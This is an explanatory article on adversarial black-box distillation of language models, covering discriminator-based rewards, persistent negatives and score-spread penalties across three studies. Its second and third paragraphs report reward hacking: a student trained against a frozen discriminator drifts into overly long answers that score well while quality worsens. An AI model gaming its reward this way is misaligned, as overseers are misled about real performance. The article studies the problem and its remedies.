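Since 2025, researchers have used the same mechanism to train language models. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The owner of a commercial teacher usually reveals only its answers and not its probabilities for each word, so a student can copy the answers but gets no assessment of its own. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a discriminator to provide one. For each prompt, it compares a teacher's answer y_T with a student's answer y_S and minimises

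−ln σ( D(y_T) − D(y_S) ),

where σ is the sigmoid. The student's reward for an answer is its score D(y_S). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score.

One experiment compared a discriminator that kept learning with one that was trained first and then frozen. After about 300 training steps against the frozen discriminator, the student model began to write excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), quite unlike the teacher model's. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the reward rises while the behaviour it should measure gets worse. Training against the discriminator that kept learning stayed stable for thousands of steps.

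The difference between fixed and retrained discriminators explains this well. The frozen one was trained on answers from a single version of the student, presumably of ordinary length, so its scores for very long answers were extrapolations. A discriminator that keeps learning is soon trained on the long answers with the label "student" and lowers their scores. Any reader would notice the exploit, unlike a small perturbation, and it arose without anyone deliberately searching for it.

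The claim of stability needs qualification because, for their main results, Ye and colleagues chose the version of each student that another language model, GPT-4o, rated highest among those whose answers had an acceptable length. A student whose answers drifted in length late in training would therefore not lower the published results. By GPT-4o's ratings, a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test, slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, at 51.7. In almost all comparisons, human judges also preferred the trained student to the alternative more than half the time, which makes it less likely that the students had merely learned to score well with an automated judge.

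### A reward that keeps moving

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the discriminator's best score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. The best score therefore changes whenever the student does. If the student stops making a certain mistake for a while, a discriminator that keeps learning no longer trains on that mistake and may not penalise it when it returns.

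To remedy this, they fill half of each training batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps. If the teacher gives answer A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the current student does the reverse, the best scores for A and B differ by ln 16, or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half of the time, mixing in their answers reduces the difference to 2.01, so the reward depends less on the latest version.

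The old answers also introduce a bias. Once the student matches the teacher exactly, the gap should be zero, but with the same old answers in the batch it is still 0.77 in favour of A. This pushes the student past its target. Keeping only recent comparisons should make this pressure fade as the student settles.

In one training run, Ma and colleagues tracked how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's. This accuracy fell below 50% six times with fresh answers only, to as low as 41%, and once with old answers mixed in, to 46%. The final students' scores, averaged over four test sets, improved by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a scale where 50 means equal to the reference answers. The improvement appeared for two kinds of student and three automated judges, but these comparisons share prompts and references, so they are not independent tests.

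Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a different weakness in the same method. The student produces eight answers to each prompt, and training uses their relative scores, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. But the discriminator is trained only to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, not to rank the student's answers among themselves. For a given average score, its loss is lowest when the student's answers all score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 1 and two student answers each score 0, the average loss is 0.313, but it rises to 0.410 if the student answers score −1 and 1.

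Over 1,500 training steps, about 8.5% of the groups had a spread of less than 15% of the overall standard deviation. Dividing by such a small spread magnifies errors. Two answers that score 1.00 and 1.02 get the same standardised rewards, −1 and 1, as two that score 0 and 2, but an error of 0.03 can reverse the order of the first pair. Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution. This reduced the share of such narrow groups to less than 2%, and they report better students across several teachers and model sizes. However, the penalty also pushes the scores of equally good answers towards the same spread, so some of the differences it produces may be arbitrary.

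The standardisation also makes a slope limit on the discriminator less useful here. Dividing every score by 100 would make the discriminator 100 times less steep but leave the standardised rewards, and so the student's training, unchanged.
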